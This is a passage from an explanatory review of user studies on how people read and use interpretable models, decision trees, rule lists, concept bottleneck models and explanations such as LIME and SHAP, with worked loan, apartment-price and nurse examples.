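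Buçinca and colleagues think the two tasks differ because forward simulation forces people to study the explanation. Someone making a decision can ignore the explanation and accept the answer on the screen, and is more likely to if reading the explanation takes effort. Neither explanation in their experiment was an interpretable model, and the participants were paid volunteers judging photographs of food, but the same problem could easily arise with a decision tree. Slack and colleagues' participants followed the tree because that was their whole task, whereas a screener who can already see a score can leave the tree unread.

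## What makes an interpretable model hard to read?

Two rule-based models that make the same predictions can differ in how long people take to read them and how many mistakes readers make. Unfamiliar terms slow readers down more than extra rules do, and rules that apply in a fixed order confuse even people who can program. Readers also tend to draw unsupported conclusions from displays they find easy.

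### Longer rules and new concepts

*How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) uses rules about imaginary aliens so that participants couldn't answer from what they already knew. In one example, the rule is that an alien should get fruit and grains on a windy weekend. The participant learns that it is the weekend and that the alien is coughing, finds another line where coughing is defined as "windy", and checks whether a list of recommended ingredients fits the rule. Other participants read rules of the same form about symptoms and medicines.

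This was the first stage of a longer project, and participants only had to check a given answer. In the next stage, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, added forward simulation and a what-if task. Both stages used rule sets, whose if-then rules have no fixed order, unlike those of a rule list. The researchers recruited 600 people online for the first stage and 900 for the second, but analysed answers from only 452 and 367 of them, mainly because the others failed the practice questions.

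The researchers varied the number of lines, the number of items in each rule's output, the number of new concepts such as "windy", and how often the features of the case appeared in the rules. They also compared naming a concept on its own line with spelling it out in every rule that used it. The table shows how many seconds each change added to the time taken to answer correctly. Each range covers the food and medicine versions.

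| Change to the rules | Narayanan and colleagues | Lage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One more new concept | 4.6 to 8.4 | 5.9 to 6.0 |
| One more line | 3.3 to 3.8 | 1.0 to 1.2 |
| One more item in each output | 1.3 to 1.7 | 1.6 to 2.4 |
| One more appearance of the case's features | 2.1 to 2.4 | 0.9 to 1.9 |
| Spelling concepts out instead of naming them | 11.8 to 15.3 less | 7.9 to 13.0 less |

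New concepts slowed people most in both stages. In the earlier stage, a new concept added only about as much time as two extra lines, but in the later one it added as much as five or six, so the ranking is better established than the size of the gap. Extra lines had a statistically significant effect in only one of the two versions of the later experiment, and repeated features had no significant effect in either. Extra lines probably slowed people less because readers can skip a line that doesn't concern the case in front of them. They couldn't skip the new concepts, at least in the earlier stage, because Narayanan and colleagues made every one necessary for the answer.

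Lage and colleagues had expected named concepts to save time, as abbreviations do, and were surprised that people read the rules faster without them. A bank might define an "overstretched" applicant as one with debts above 35% of income and an income under 45 thousand. The rule "refuse overstretched applicants" is shorter than one that states both conditions, but a clerk who doesn't know the term has to look up its definition. Lage and colleagues suggest testing whether the result holds for concepts that are familiar or recur often. It may well not hold for familiar ones, since a nurse doesn't need to look up "fever". The subscales in COMPAS are closer to the aliens' "windy", because a judge wouldn't know from everyday experience what goes into them.

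### Why accuracy changed less than speed

None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy in the later experiments. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, and think people coped with harder rules by taking longer. The researchers had also used practice questions to screen out more than half of the recruits, including many who would probably have made mistakes. In the earlier experiments, accuracy fell slightly as the rules got longer and rose slightly as new concepts were added. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that a harder task sometimes makes people concentrate.

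An operator with a deadline can't always take longer. In pilot studies, participants told to hurry preferred to guess rather than risk giving no answer. On a busy ward, some of the delays in the table would therefore probably become errors.

The type of question affected accuracy more than the form of the rules did. What-if questions took about 9 to 21 seconds longer than forward simulation questions, and people got them wrong more often. In the experiments on length, someone with a 90% chance of getting a forward simulation question right would have had a 62% to 69% chance on a what-if question.

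The overall size of a decision tree is also a poor guide to how hard it is to read. Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, asked 69 people 98 questions about trees with 3 to 11 end points and varying numbers of branches at each fork. Difficulty depended most on how far down the tree a person had to go to answer the question. A large tree can therefore be easy to use for the many cases decided near the top.

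### Tables, trees and rule lists

The same model can appear in several formats. The decision tree for the loan applicant, for example, also works as a rule list:

- If the applicant has 3 or more missed payments, refuse.
- Else if debts are at most 35% of income, approve.
- Else if income is under 45 thousand, refuse.
- Else approve.

It also works as a decision table, in which every applicant fits exactly one row:

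| Missed payments | Debts | Income | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | any | any | refuse |
| fewer than 3 | 35% or less | any | approve |
| fewer than 3 | over 35% | under 45 thousand | refuse |
| fewer than 3 | over 35% | 45 thousand or more | approve |

In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) compared decision tables with binary trees, rules that test one feature at a time, and oblique rules, which test a weighted sum of several features. Participants classified cases, checked statements about a model, and judged whether two models were equivalent. They were significantly more accurate, faster and more confident with tables, and most said tables were easiest to use.

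As Piltaver and colleagues point out, the participants were business students who had never used any of the formats, so the result may not apply to people with practice. Tables also grow quickly as features are added. A full table for ten yes-or-no features needs 1,024 rows, although merging rows, as in the loan example, can shorten it considerably. The advantage of tables is therefore most useful for models with few features.

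People's opinions also favour trees over rules. Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) showed 50 students pairs of models and asked which they understood better. According to Piltaver and colleagues, the students tended to choose trees. Piltaver and colleagues also report that the students found complex models harder to understand, but Lage and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that larger models can be easier. The study recorded only opinions and didn't test whether the students could use the models they preferred.

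In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) gave 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning two models to read, a tree with 31 nodes and a much shorter rule list. Both imitated a random forest that predicted diabetes. The students answered five questions about each model and skipped any they couldn't work out in a minute or two. On average, they did significantly better with the tree, despite its size.

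Students had particular trouble with the rule list when its order mattered. On a question that required them to see that only the first three lines were relevant to patients taking arthritis medication, 65% answered correctly, compared with 91% on the matching question about the tree. The tree and the list were different models with slightly different questions, so the format may not explain the whole gap. But all the students knew how to program and had seen "else if" many times, so a clerk or nurse would probably find the list at least as confusing.

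Someone who reads only the third line of the loan list could make this mistake, concluding that anyone with an income under 45 thousand is refused. But an applicant who earns 30 thousand, has no missed payments and owes 20% of income gets the loan under the second line, so the third line doesn't apply. Each row of the table repeats the conditions that a reader of the list has to remember. This makes the table longer, but lets people read any row on its own without making the mistake.

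Some rule lists are easier to read because the order of their rules doesn't matter. In the CORELS list for Broward County, all three rules predict arrest, so a reader can check them in any order and reach the same prediction. An analyst who has to use a rule list could look for one of this kind.

### Conclusions that a display doesn't support

Even people who follow a model correctly can draw unsupported conclusions from it. In the tree that Bastani and colleagues extracted, a diagnosis of fungal nail infection moved some patients over 50 with high cholesterol into the group at low risk of diabetes. A reader might conclude that the infection protects against diabetes. A physician told the researchers that the two have no known connection, and suggested that these patients had recently seen a doctor, who may have advised them on lowering their risk.

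Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, measured how often people make this kind of leap. They recruited 200 people in the UK, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning, and gave each a decision tree or a logistic regression that predicted the risk of a chronic disease. Participants saw the model in four ways:

- the tree diagram or the formula itself
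- a bar chart of how important each feature was overall
- a map of how the output changed with two features while the others stayed fixed
- a sentence describing a change that would reverse the output

For each display, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The display settled only one of them. For example, the bar chart showed how much the model relied on body mass index and insulin, but not whether higher values raised the risk. The map showed the effect of changing two features, which the researchers had picked at random, but not whether they were the most important ones.

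When the display contained the answer, 85% of participants judged the statement correctly with the map, 68% with the bar chart, 53% with the sentence and 50% with the model itself. When the answer was missing, only 39% recognised this with the sentence, and the study's statistical analysis implies that between a fifth and just over a quarter recognised it with each of the other displays. Guessing at random among the three answers would have been right a third of the time.

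Some of this may come from the quiz, because people probably expect a factual statement to be true or false. Participants chose "cannot infer" for fewer than a quarter of the statements, although it was correct for half of them. But reluctance to choose that answer doesn't easily explain why, with the bar chart and with the model itself, people who drew an unsupported conclusion were significantly more confident than those who correctly answered "cannot infer".

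Participants found the map and the bar chart easiest, but these displays also misled them most. Participants who saw the decision tree were somewhat worse at recognising what a display left out than those who saw the regression. Like the school and housing staff in the study by Bell and colleagues, they tended to assume that the feature in the tree's first question was the most important. Xuan and colleagues conclude that a model that looks simple may lead to more misreading, although the difference between the tree and the regression was only just significant.

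### Data scientists and the spike at age 38

Professional training doesn't reliably prevent these mistakes. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Six worked with the graphs of an additive model, and five with SHAP charts of boosted trees. The researchers had planted faults in the data. For instance, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, imitating software that fills in missing values with the average. This produced a sharp spike in predicted income at that age.

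Four of the 11 questioned the spike. One of the others, who was using the additive model, said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems the researchers had prepared, but rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Some said they trusted the software because it was publicly available and widely used.

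The pneumonia team had reacted very differently to the asthma finding because it contradicted something they were sure of. A person can easily invent a reason for an odd spike in income at 38. People therefore notice a fault in a readable model most reliably when they have a firm expectation of what the model should show.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. The charts showed a score, which is the amount a feature adds to the model's total before the model turns that total into a probability. Only 5.6% of respondents described the score accurately for a single prediction, and only 1.9% did so for the graph of one feature. About half thought the scores were something else, such as the model's predictions. These figures combine people who saw the additive model with people who saw SHAP charts, so they don't show how well people understood the additive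 model alone.

Other results favour the additive model. People who saw its graphs answered factual questions about them more accurately, felt more confident and reported less mental effort. The researchers also swapped the feature names for some respondents, so that the features with the least effect appeared to matter most. This made people doubt the model more when they saw the additive model than when they saw SHAP charts.

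Despite their doubts, people who saw the scrambled charts rated the model about as ready for use as those who saw the correct ones. About two-thirds of all respondents rated it above neutral. Respondents who were more experienced or who read the charts more accurately gave lower ratings.

### Presenting a model to an operator

Designers often try to make a model readable by cutting features, which helps but can reduce accuracy. In the study by Xuan and colleagues, the regression used seven features and was right 81% of the time, while the tree used three and was right 77% of the time. Replacing an invented category with its plain definition does not change the model's predictions or accuracy, and in the alien experiments it saved more time than removing several lines. Replacing unfamiliar terms is therefore usually the better first step.

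None of these experiments tested rounded numbers, but rounding makes hand calculation easier. It works best after a change of units. In the loan regression, rounding the weights to one decimal place would reduce the weight on debts from 0.03 to zero. If the bank first changes the units to tens of percentage points for debts and tens of thousands for income, the weights become 0.8, 0.3 and −0.2, and the calculated risk doesn't change. Any further rounding changes the model. The bank should then test the rounded version and use it in its software, because otherwise a clerk who checks a borderline case with rounded weights could reach a different decision than the software.

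The result on depth suggests showing only the tree's path for the present case. The screen for the original loan applicant would show: 2 missed payments (fewer than 3), debts of 40% (over 35%), income of 50 thousand (at least 45 thousand), approve. A clerk can check those three facts in seconds without finding the right branches. But the path alone doesn't show how a third missed payment would affect the decision, so the clerk also needs access to the whole tree or a way to enter the corrected figure.

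Xuan and colleagues doubt that stating a display's limits would be enough to stop readers from over-reading it. A display leaves out too many things to list, and nobody knows whether readers would apply the warnings. In the study by Kaur and colleagues, most of the data scientists misunderstood the scores even though they had a tutorial that explained them. Xuan and colleagues suggest adding a second display to show what the first leaves out, such as a chart of feature importance next to a map of two features, but they didn't test this, and a second display also takes time to read.

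A short warning about one specific mistake is more likely to work than a general list of limits. For example, a bar chart of feature importance could include the warning "longer bars do not mean higher risk". To find out which warnings operators need, a hospital or bank could use Xuan and colleagues' method and ask a few of its own staff to judge statements about the display, including some that can't be judged from the display alone.

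## Does seeing a model's workings help people correct it?

Operators should overrule even a good model when they know a decisive fact that it lacks. For example, a model may predict very accurately who will go to the cinema this week, but anyone who knows that someone has just broken a leg should ignore its prediction for that person. Psychologists call this the broken-leg problem. In the largest experiments on whether seeing how a model works helps people correct its errors, showing them the model's weights never helped and often made them worse at it. A more recent study found modest gains from a kind of model whose parts people can check and change.

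Operators often have information that the model doesn't use. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues list eleven published examples. One model screens patients for sleep apnoea with five yes-or-no features, while the doctor also has the medical records, an interview with the patient and 28 features that the model leaves out. Another predicts wildfires mostly from terrain and temperature, while local officials may know about past arson and hazardous industries.

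But people also overrule good models for bad reasons. In 1989 the psychologists Dawes, Faust and Meehl warned that "clinicians apparently identify too many 'exceptions'" (quoted by CogSci Summaries, a website of notes on research papers). They added that judges are more accurate overall when they rely only on the formula. For a yes-or-no decision, overruling improves accuracy only if the model is wrong in more than half of the cases the operator overrules. Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 cases, and an operator overrules 12 of its answers, 5 of which were wrong. The operator corrects 5 answers and spoils 7, which leaves 78 right.

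### A proof about graded outputs

*Why Interpretability in Machine Learning?* (Varshney, Khanduri and colleagues, 2018) gives a mathematical proof that a person makes fewer errors with an interpretable model than with a black box. The proof treats the model and the person as two sensors. The model computes a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely its evidence is if the true answer is yes than if it is no. It sends a rounded version of this ratio to the person, who combines it with their own information to decide. In the proof, a black box can send only two messages, yes or no, while an interpretable model can send three or more, much as a decision tree sorts cases into several groups.

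An invented example shows why the extra messages help. Half of a nurse's patients have an infection, and a model gives each patient a grade from 1 to 4.

| Grade | Share of infected patients | Share of other patients | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 50% | 0.1 |
| 2 | 15% | 30% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 30% | 15% | 2 |
| 4 | 50% | 5% | 10 |

The nurse also checks for a symptom found in 75% of infected patients and 25% of uninfected patients. Its likelihood ratio is 3 if present and 1/3 if absent. The nurse combines the two pieces of evidence by multiplying their likelihood ratios, and treats the patient if the result is above 1.

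If the model reports only "infected" for grades 3 and 4 and "not infected" for grades 1 and 2, its message has a ratio of 4 or 1/4. The symptom never outweighs it, so the nurse always follows the model and is wrong about 20% of patients. If the nurse sees the grades, the symptom can outweigh the weaker grades. A patient with grade 3 and no symptom has a combined ratio of 2/3 and goes untreated, while a patient with grade 4 and no symptom has a ratio of 3.3 and gets treatment. The nurse's error rate falls to about 16%.

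The general proof uses a quantity called Chernoff information:

C = −log (the minimum, over λ between 0 and 1, of Σ pⱼ^(1−λ) × qⱼ^λ).

Here pⱼ and qⱼ are the shares of yes cases and no cases that receive message j. Merging two messages with different likelihood ratios makes the sum larger and C smaller. In the example, C is 0.30 with four grades and 0.22 with two. The larger C is, the faster errors become rare as independent evidence accumulates. In a single decision, extra grades can't hurt a person who combines evidence perfectly, but they don't always help. If the symptom's ratio were 1.5 instead of 3, it would not outweigh any grade, and the nurse would make the same decisions with four grades as with two.

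This argument holds even if the nurse can't see how the model works. A black box can report a probability or a grade as easily as a logistic regression can. Varshney and colleagues acknowledge that their definition does not separate a truly interpretable model from a black box with a graded score. By that definition, the current Epic sepsis score would count as interpretable because it runs from 0 to 100. The proof is therefore a good reason to show operators a score instead of only an alert, but it isn't a reason to choose a model whose workings they can see.

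A better argument for readable models is that operators need to know which features the model used so they don't count a fact twice, such as a fever already included in the score. The proof avoids this problem by assuming that the person's information is independent of the model's, given the true answer. Varshney and colleagues expect their conclusion to hold for overlapping information too, but they haven't proved it. They also assume that the person combines the evidence perfectly and that data is unlimited, which makes every type of model equally accurate.

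### Apartment prices with the weights shown or hidden

Real people combine evidence less well. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested how they do it in four experiments with 3,800 people in the United States, and published the full results in 2021. Participants estimated what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for, with a linear model to help them. The version with two features was

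price = −$260,000 + $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet.

The other version kept these numbers and added weights for six more features, such as total rooms and distance from the subway. Some participants saw the weights, while others saw a box labelled "model", with arrows from the features it used. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment and the same predictions, rounded to the nearest $100,000. Any difference between the groups therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

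In the first experiment, 998 people had a model and 252 did not. Both groups practised on ten apartments and learned the real price of each. For each of twelve new apartments, those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. The last two apartments were unusual. The first three columns below show averages over the ten ordinary apartments, and the last column covers one of the unusual ones, for which the model predicted $1.5 million.

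| Model | Error in guessing the model's output | Gap between own estimate and model's | Gap between own estimate and sale price | Estimate for the strange apartment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, weights shown | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 | $1.48 million |
| Eight features, weights shown | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 | $1.38 million |
| Two features, weights hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 | $1.36 million |
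| Eight features, weights hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 | $1.25 million |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 | – |

Seeing two weights clearly helped people predict the model's output, while people who saw eight weights did worst. But those who saw two weights followed the model's predictions no more closely than those who had the eight-feature black box, although they said they were slightly more confident in the predictions.

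The planned comparison of the four groups found no significant difference in the accuracy of their estimates either. A later analysis found that people who saw eight weights did slightly worse than the rest, but the largest gap between any two groups was only about 1% of the average price.

Participants did much better with any of the four versions of the model than with no model. But they would have done better still by copying its predictions, which missed the sale prices of the ten ordinary apartments by only about $165,000 on average, judging by the figures in the paper's appendix. This fits the warning about making too many exceptions, since participants moved away from a model that was usually closer to the sale price than they were.

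### Three bathrooms in 726 square feet

The strange apartment had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The researchers invented it to exploit the large weight on bathrooms. The two-feature model adds $1,050,000 for the three bathrooms and $726,000 for the floor area, then subtracts $260,000, which gives a predicted price of $1,516,000. With one bathroom, the same apartment would be priced at $816,000. The weight probably works for ordinary apartments because those with more bathrooms tend to be more luxurious in other ways, but hardly any buyer would pay an extra $700,000 for two more bathrooms in a small apartment.

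An invented apartment has no sale price, so the researchers measured how much people's estimates differed from the model's. People who saw the model's weights stayed closer to its inflated prediction, by about $125,000 on average, although the researchers had expected them to move further from it.

The other unusual apartment was a real one with one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet. It sold for $649,000, while the two-feature model predicted $1.19 million. People without a model gave better estimates than people with one, and those who saw the model's weights did worse than those who didn't.

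The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new people and prices divided by ten, in case New York prices had confused people from elsewhere. The results were almost the same. For the apartment with three bathrooms, the model predicted $150,000. People who saw two weights estimated $146,000, while those who used the eight-feature black box estimated $122,000.

### Why the weights did harm

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two causes. One is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already in view. When participants gave their final estimate, the screen still showed their guess of what the model would predict. Those who saw the model's two weights could work out that it would give a very high price, so they saw two high numbers, their own guess and the model's prediction. Those who couldn't see the weights apparently assumed that the model would adjust for the odd layout,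 so they guessed a lower price. That mistaken guess may have pulled their final estimate in the right direction.

The other suggested cause is information overload. People looking at the model's weights may have paid less attention to the apartment and missed how odd it was.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before they heard anything about a model. They then saw the model's predictions and could revise their estimates. The researchers measured how far each person moved with a quantity called weight of advice:

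weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|.

A value of 0 means the person ignored the model, and 1 means they adopted its prediction. The averages ranged from 0.55 to 0.64. At 0.6, someone who first said $900,000 and then saw a prediction of $1.5 million would settle on $1.26 million. Seeing the weights no longer made people worse at correcting the model's prediction for either unusual apartment. They had already examined each apartment without distraction and had their own first estimate in front of them.

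In the fourth experiment, 800 people worked with only the two-feature model and did not have to guess its output. For the unusual apartments, half the participants saw a red message pointing out the strange combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asking them to take it into account. Without the message, people estimated $1.43 million for the apartment with three bathrooms if they saw the weights and $1.32 million if they didn't. With the message, both groups estimated $1.27 million. The pattern was similar for a second invented apartment, which had three bathrooms in only 350 square feet.

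Nobody in this experiment guessed the model's output, so anchoring on that guess can't explain why showing the weights still did harm. Overload seems an unlikely cause, because two weights are not much to read and, in the first experiment, people who saw eight weights departed further from the inflated price than those who saw two. A formula may also give people a reason to accept the output. At $350,000 a bathroom, they can see that the model calculated $1.5 million correctly. The researchers did not record how participants reasoned, so the experiments don't show which explanation is right.

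### What the two remedies can catch

Warning operators about unusual cases requires software that recognises them, and the researchers suggest training a separate model to do this. Such software can detect a strange combination of recorded features, like one bedroom and three bathrooms, but not something nobody has entered, like a broken leg. Asking operators for their own estimate first could help with both kinds of case, since they would have to think about everything they know about the case.

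That estimate may not stay independent for long. In a small side experiment, participants saw the model after each estimate rather than after all twelve. Those who saw two weights soon made first estimates closer to the model's predictions, probably because they had absorbed the weights. This would often improve their estimates, but they would also pick up the model's mistakes. An official who reads the same simple formula every day could also absorb its weights, and might come to believe that a third bathroom by itself adds $350,000 to a home's value.

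These experiments tested members of the public on one subject with one type of model. All the evidence about errors comes from three small apartments that the model overpriced for the same reason. An experienced estate agent might notice the bathrooms immediately. The black box was also more open than many commercial ones because its arrows showed which features it used.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did find the error themselves by looking at the weights. They noticed that the model valued extra bathrooms too highly, and then designed the strange apartments. Like the pneumonia team, they had time to study the model and were looking for weak points, whereas their participants had to price one apartment after another.

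### Models that name what they detect

The apartment weights described the market in general, so participants could not check them against the apartment in front of them. A concept bottleneck model displays traits that people can check against the image. Given a photograph x of a bird, for example, a deep network first detects which of a few named traits, or concepts, are present, such as a striped chest. Its output is a list of traits, c = g(x). A simple model then predicts the species from that list alone, y = f(c).

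A person can check the photograph for stripes on the chest, even though nobody can follow the network's calculation. If the network missed the stripes, the person can switch that trait on, and the simple model recalculates its answer. The traits are a bottleneck because no other information from the image reaches the final prediction. Correcting them therefore changes the simple model's inputs, whereas correcting an added explanation need not affect the output.

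Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested such models with 705 people. Of these, 363 judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, using traits such as time pressure and a request for a reply. The other 342 decided which of two sparrow species a photograph showed, using traits such as a white throat or plain sides. Each model fed six traits into a logistic regression. Participants judged ten items and never learned whether they were right. The researchers chose the items so that the model was right on eight.

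| Help from the model | Emails judged correctly | Sparrows judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and traits | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and traits that people could change | 83% | 83% |

People who saw the traits did significantly better than people working alone, and on average they slightly beat the model's own 80%. Compared with people who saw only the model's answer, they did only 2 to 4 percentage points better, and none of these gains was statistically significant. This second comparison is more relevant to the choice between an interpretable model and a black box.

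Seeing the traits helped most clearly with emails that the model misjudged. People who saw the answer and the traits judged 68% of these correctly, compared with 55% for people who saw only the answer. The apartment experiments found no such error correction, but this difference was only just significant, and the group that could also change the traits showed no significant gain of this kind.

In the sparrow task, by contrast, all three forms of help improved people's accuracy when the model was right, but none significantly improved it when the model was wrong. Judging from the overall scores, people working alone got roughly 70% of the photographs the model misjudged right, while people with help got between 50% and 60%. Those differences were not significant either, but they are what one would expect if some participants accepted the model's wrong answers.

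### Who changed the traits

Participants were more likely to change traits that the model had got wrong than those it had got right. With the sparrows, they changed 33% of the wrong traits and 5% of the right ones. With the emails, they changed 22% and 9%. The difference may be smaller for emails because people can see whether a bird has a white throat but may disagree about whether an email conveys time pressure.

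People judged 88% of sparrow photographs correctly when they changed at least one trait and 79% when they changed none. For emails, there was no difference.

About a third of the people who could change the traits never did. When Bogani and colleagues left them out of the sparrow results, the remaining group's accuracy rose to 86%, significantly better than the 79% accuracy of people who saw only the answer. But the groups being compared were no longer random, and the people who used the controls may simply have been more careful. The researchers think this is unlikely to explain the whole gain, since leaving out the same kind of people made no difference with the emails. That is reasonable but not conclusive, because careful people may gain more from looking closely at a bird's markings than from rereading an email.

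Bogani and colleagues conclude that these models help most when people find the task difficult, the traits are easy to recognise, and people use the controls. The two experiments differed in several ways, so they don't show how much each condition matters. The researchers also checked by hand that every trait was visible in the sparrow photographs. In ordinary use, a user couldn't check the chest of a bird facing away from the camera.

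People also use the controls to explore. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), experts changed traits about as often to correct errors as for other reasons, such as to see how the model's answer would change. They made fewer changes as the study went on, which the researchers attribute to the experts' growing understanding of the model. The experts also said they gave its predictions little weight. If experts mainly trust their own judgement, a model may have little effect on their decisions even when they understand it well.

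### Do visible curves make people use a model more?

Many people avoid algorithms that they have seen make mistakes, even when the algorithm predicts better than they do. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, tested whether an interpretable model reduces it. They asked 280 people to predict hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and the time. An additive model could help them, and the researchers told everyone that its average error was about 80 bicycles. Only half the participants saw the model's curves, which showed, for example, how predicted rentals changed with temperature.

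Most participants then had to choose once, before making 20 predictions, whether to use the model. Of those who had seen the curves, 63.9% chose it, compared with 60.2% of those who hadn't, a difference that was not significant. With only 180 people making this choice, the data are compatible with anything from a drop of about 11 percentage points to a rise of about 18.

Letting people adjust the output had a much larger effect. When participants had to accept the model's predictions unchanged, 51.1% chose to use it, compared with 73.9% when they could move each prediction by up to 50 bicycles. Average error also fell, from 128 bicycles to 110. A further group saw every prediction and could change it as much as they liked. Their average error was 100, still worse than the model's own error of about 80.

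People who had seen the curves made slightly smaller errors, averaging 109 bicycles compared with 116, but this difference could also be due to chance. Bohlen and colleagues estimate that they would have needed about 1,300 participants to detect an effect of that size reliably. They add that participants saw the curves before they knew they would have to choose, and may not have studied them. The curves described the model as a whole and did not explain any particular prediction.

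A later experiment by some of the same researchers gave people more reason to study the curves. Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, deliberately trained an additive model on too little data, so that some of its curves looked implausible. One curve predicted more rentals in high winds. The researchers told 42 participants that the model was flawed and let them practise with feedback on 16 cases, half of which the model predicted badly.

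On new cases, the participants' average error was 99 bicycles, compared with 121 for the model. When asked to pick the range of a feature where the model was most wrong, they chose correctly 33% of the time, twice the rate of random guessing. So people can learn to improve on a poor additive model. But everyone saw the curves, and a group without them might have done just as well by using the feedback or by knowing that few people cycle in strong winds. The session also took 74 minutes on average, far longer than most operators would have.

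### When visible workings help an operator weigh an output

To contextualise an output, an operator first has to notice something the model missed, then decide how far to adjust. Visible weights are more useful for deciding on the adjustment than for noticing what was missed. Noticing depends mainly on looking at the case, and the apartment experiments suggest that displaying weights can interfere with this.

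Operators don't need to know a model's weights to correct it for the most decisive facts. If an estate agent learns that the city is about to demolish a building, the model's price for an apartment in it is useless, whatever the weight on bathrooms. The agent only needs a list of the model's features to see that the demolition isn't among them. The broken-leg example is the same kind of case, so it supports interpretable models less than it may seem to.

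Seeing the weights helps more with facts of moderate importance. Suppose an apartment has a roof terrace, which the model ignores, and the agent thinks buyers value it about as much as 100 extra square feet indoors. The formula puts 100 square feet at $100,000, so the agent can add that amount to the model's estimate. An agent with a black box could enter a larger floor area and see how much the estimate changes, but the change might differ for the next apartment. The bathroom weight would be a bad guide, because an extra bathroom does not add $350,000 to the value of a small apartment.

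When a model relies on a wrong fact, the operator needs to be able to see and change that fact. The sparrow experiment is the best evidence that people can do this. A bank could likewise let its clerks correct the facts behind a loan score, whatever type of model produced it. For images and free text, a concept bottleneck gives the operator concepts to check, which most deep networks do not provide.

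Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest asking operators for their own judgement before they see the model, and hiding its workings until they ask to see them. The third experiment supports the first suggestion, but none of the four experiments tested the second. Hiding the workings would keep them from distracting people who don't need them, but it would rely on operators to ask. In the email and sparrow experiments, about a third of the people who could change the traits never did.

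## Can an added explanation make a black box usable?

An added explanation, such as a heatmap that marks a suspected fault on a circuit board, can help operators when they can check it against the case in front of them. But lists of influential features and written reasons did not improve decisions in several experiments, and in some they made people follow the model more often even when it was wrong.

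LIME and SHAP are the two best-known methods for explaining predictions made from a table of features. The small loan network with three hidden units can illustrate what each method produces. The network estimates a 65% risk of default for the applicant with 3 missed payments, debts equal to 40% of income and an income of 50 thousand, so the bank refuses the loan.

### LIME fits a simple formula around one case

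LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describes how a model behaves near a single case. The software makes many random variants of the case and runs the black box on each. It then looks for the weighted sum g that best matches the black box f, by making this total as small as possible:

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))².

Here z ranges over the variants, and π(z) is larger for variants closer to the original case. A limit on the number of features keeps the explanation short.

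Eight variants are enough to do this by hand. They combine 2 or 4 missed payments with debts of 30% or 50% and an income of 40 or 60 thousand, and all are weighted equally. The network's predicted risk averages 43% for the variants with 2 missed payments and 81% for those with 4, so the fitted formula adds about 19 percentage points for each missed payment. By the same method, it adds 8 points for each extra 10 percentage points of debt and subtracts 7 for each extra 10 thousand of income.

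The formula works well for small changes but less well for larger ones. For 2 missed payments it gives a risk of 43%, close to the network's 45%, but for no missed payments it gives 6% while the network gives 17%. Even for the original applicant it gives 62% instead of 65%, because a straight line can't match the network's curve exactly.

The result also depends on the choice of variants. If they were all very close to the applicant, the effect of debts would be about 10 points instead of 8. LIME normally picks its variants at random, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) lists this sampling as one source of uncertainty in LIME's explanations. An operator who sees one list of weights can't tell how much they would change in a second run. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that sometimes no simple formula fits, and suggest measuring the fit and showing it to the user.

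### SHAP divides up one prediction

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which takes the difference between a model's prediction for one case and its average prediction, and divides it among the features. To keep the arithmetic short, this example starts from one typical applicant instead of the average, with no missed payments, debts of 20% and an income of 40 thousand. The table shows the network's output as the refused applicant's values replace the typical ones.

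| Facts taken from the refused applicant | Risk |
|---|---|
| None | 16.8% |
| Missed payments | 48.5% |
| Debts | 25.4% |
| Income | 11.9% |
| Missed payments and debts | 69.8% |
| Missed payments and income | 37.8% |
| Debts and income | 16.8% |
| All three | 64.6% |

The effect of the missed payments depends on when they enter. They add 31.7 points if they go in first, 44.4 after debts, 25.9 after income and 47.8 if they go in last. Three features can enter in six orders, and missed payments come first in two of them and last in two. Their SHAP value is the average over all six:

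(2 × 31.7 + 44.4 + 25.9 + 2 × 47.8) / 6 = 38.2 points.

Debts get 16.2 points and income gets −6.6. The three values and the starting 16.8% add up to exactly 64.6%. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of dividing a prediction meets three conditions: the shares add up to the prediction, a missing feature gets no share, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes to give it more effect.

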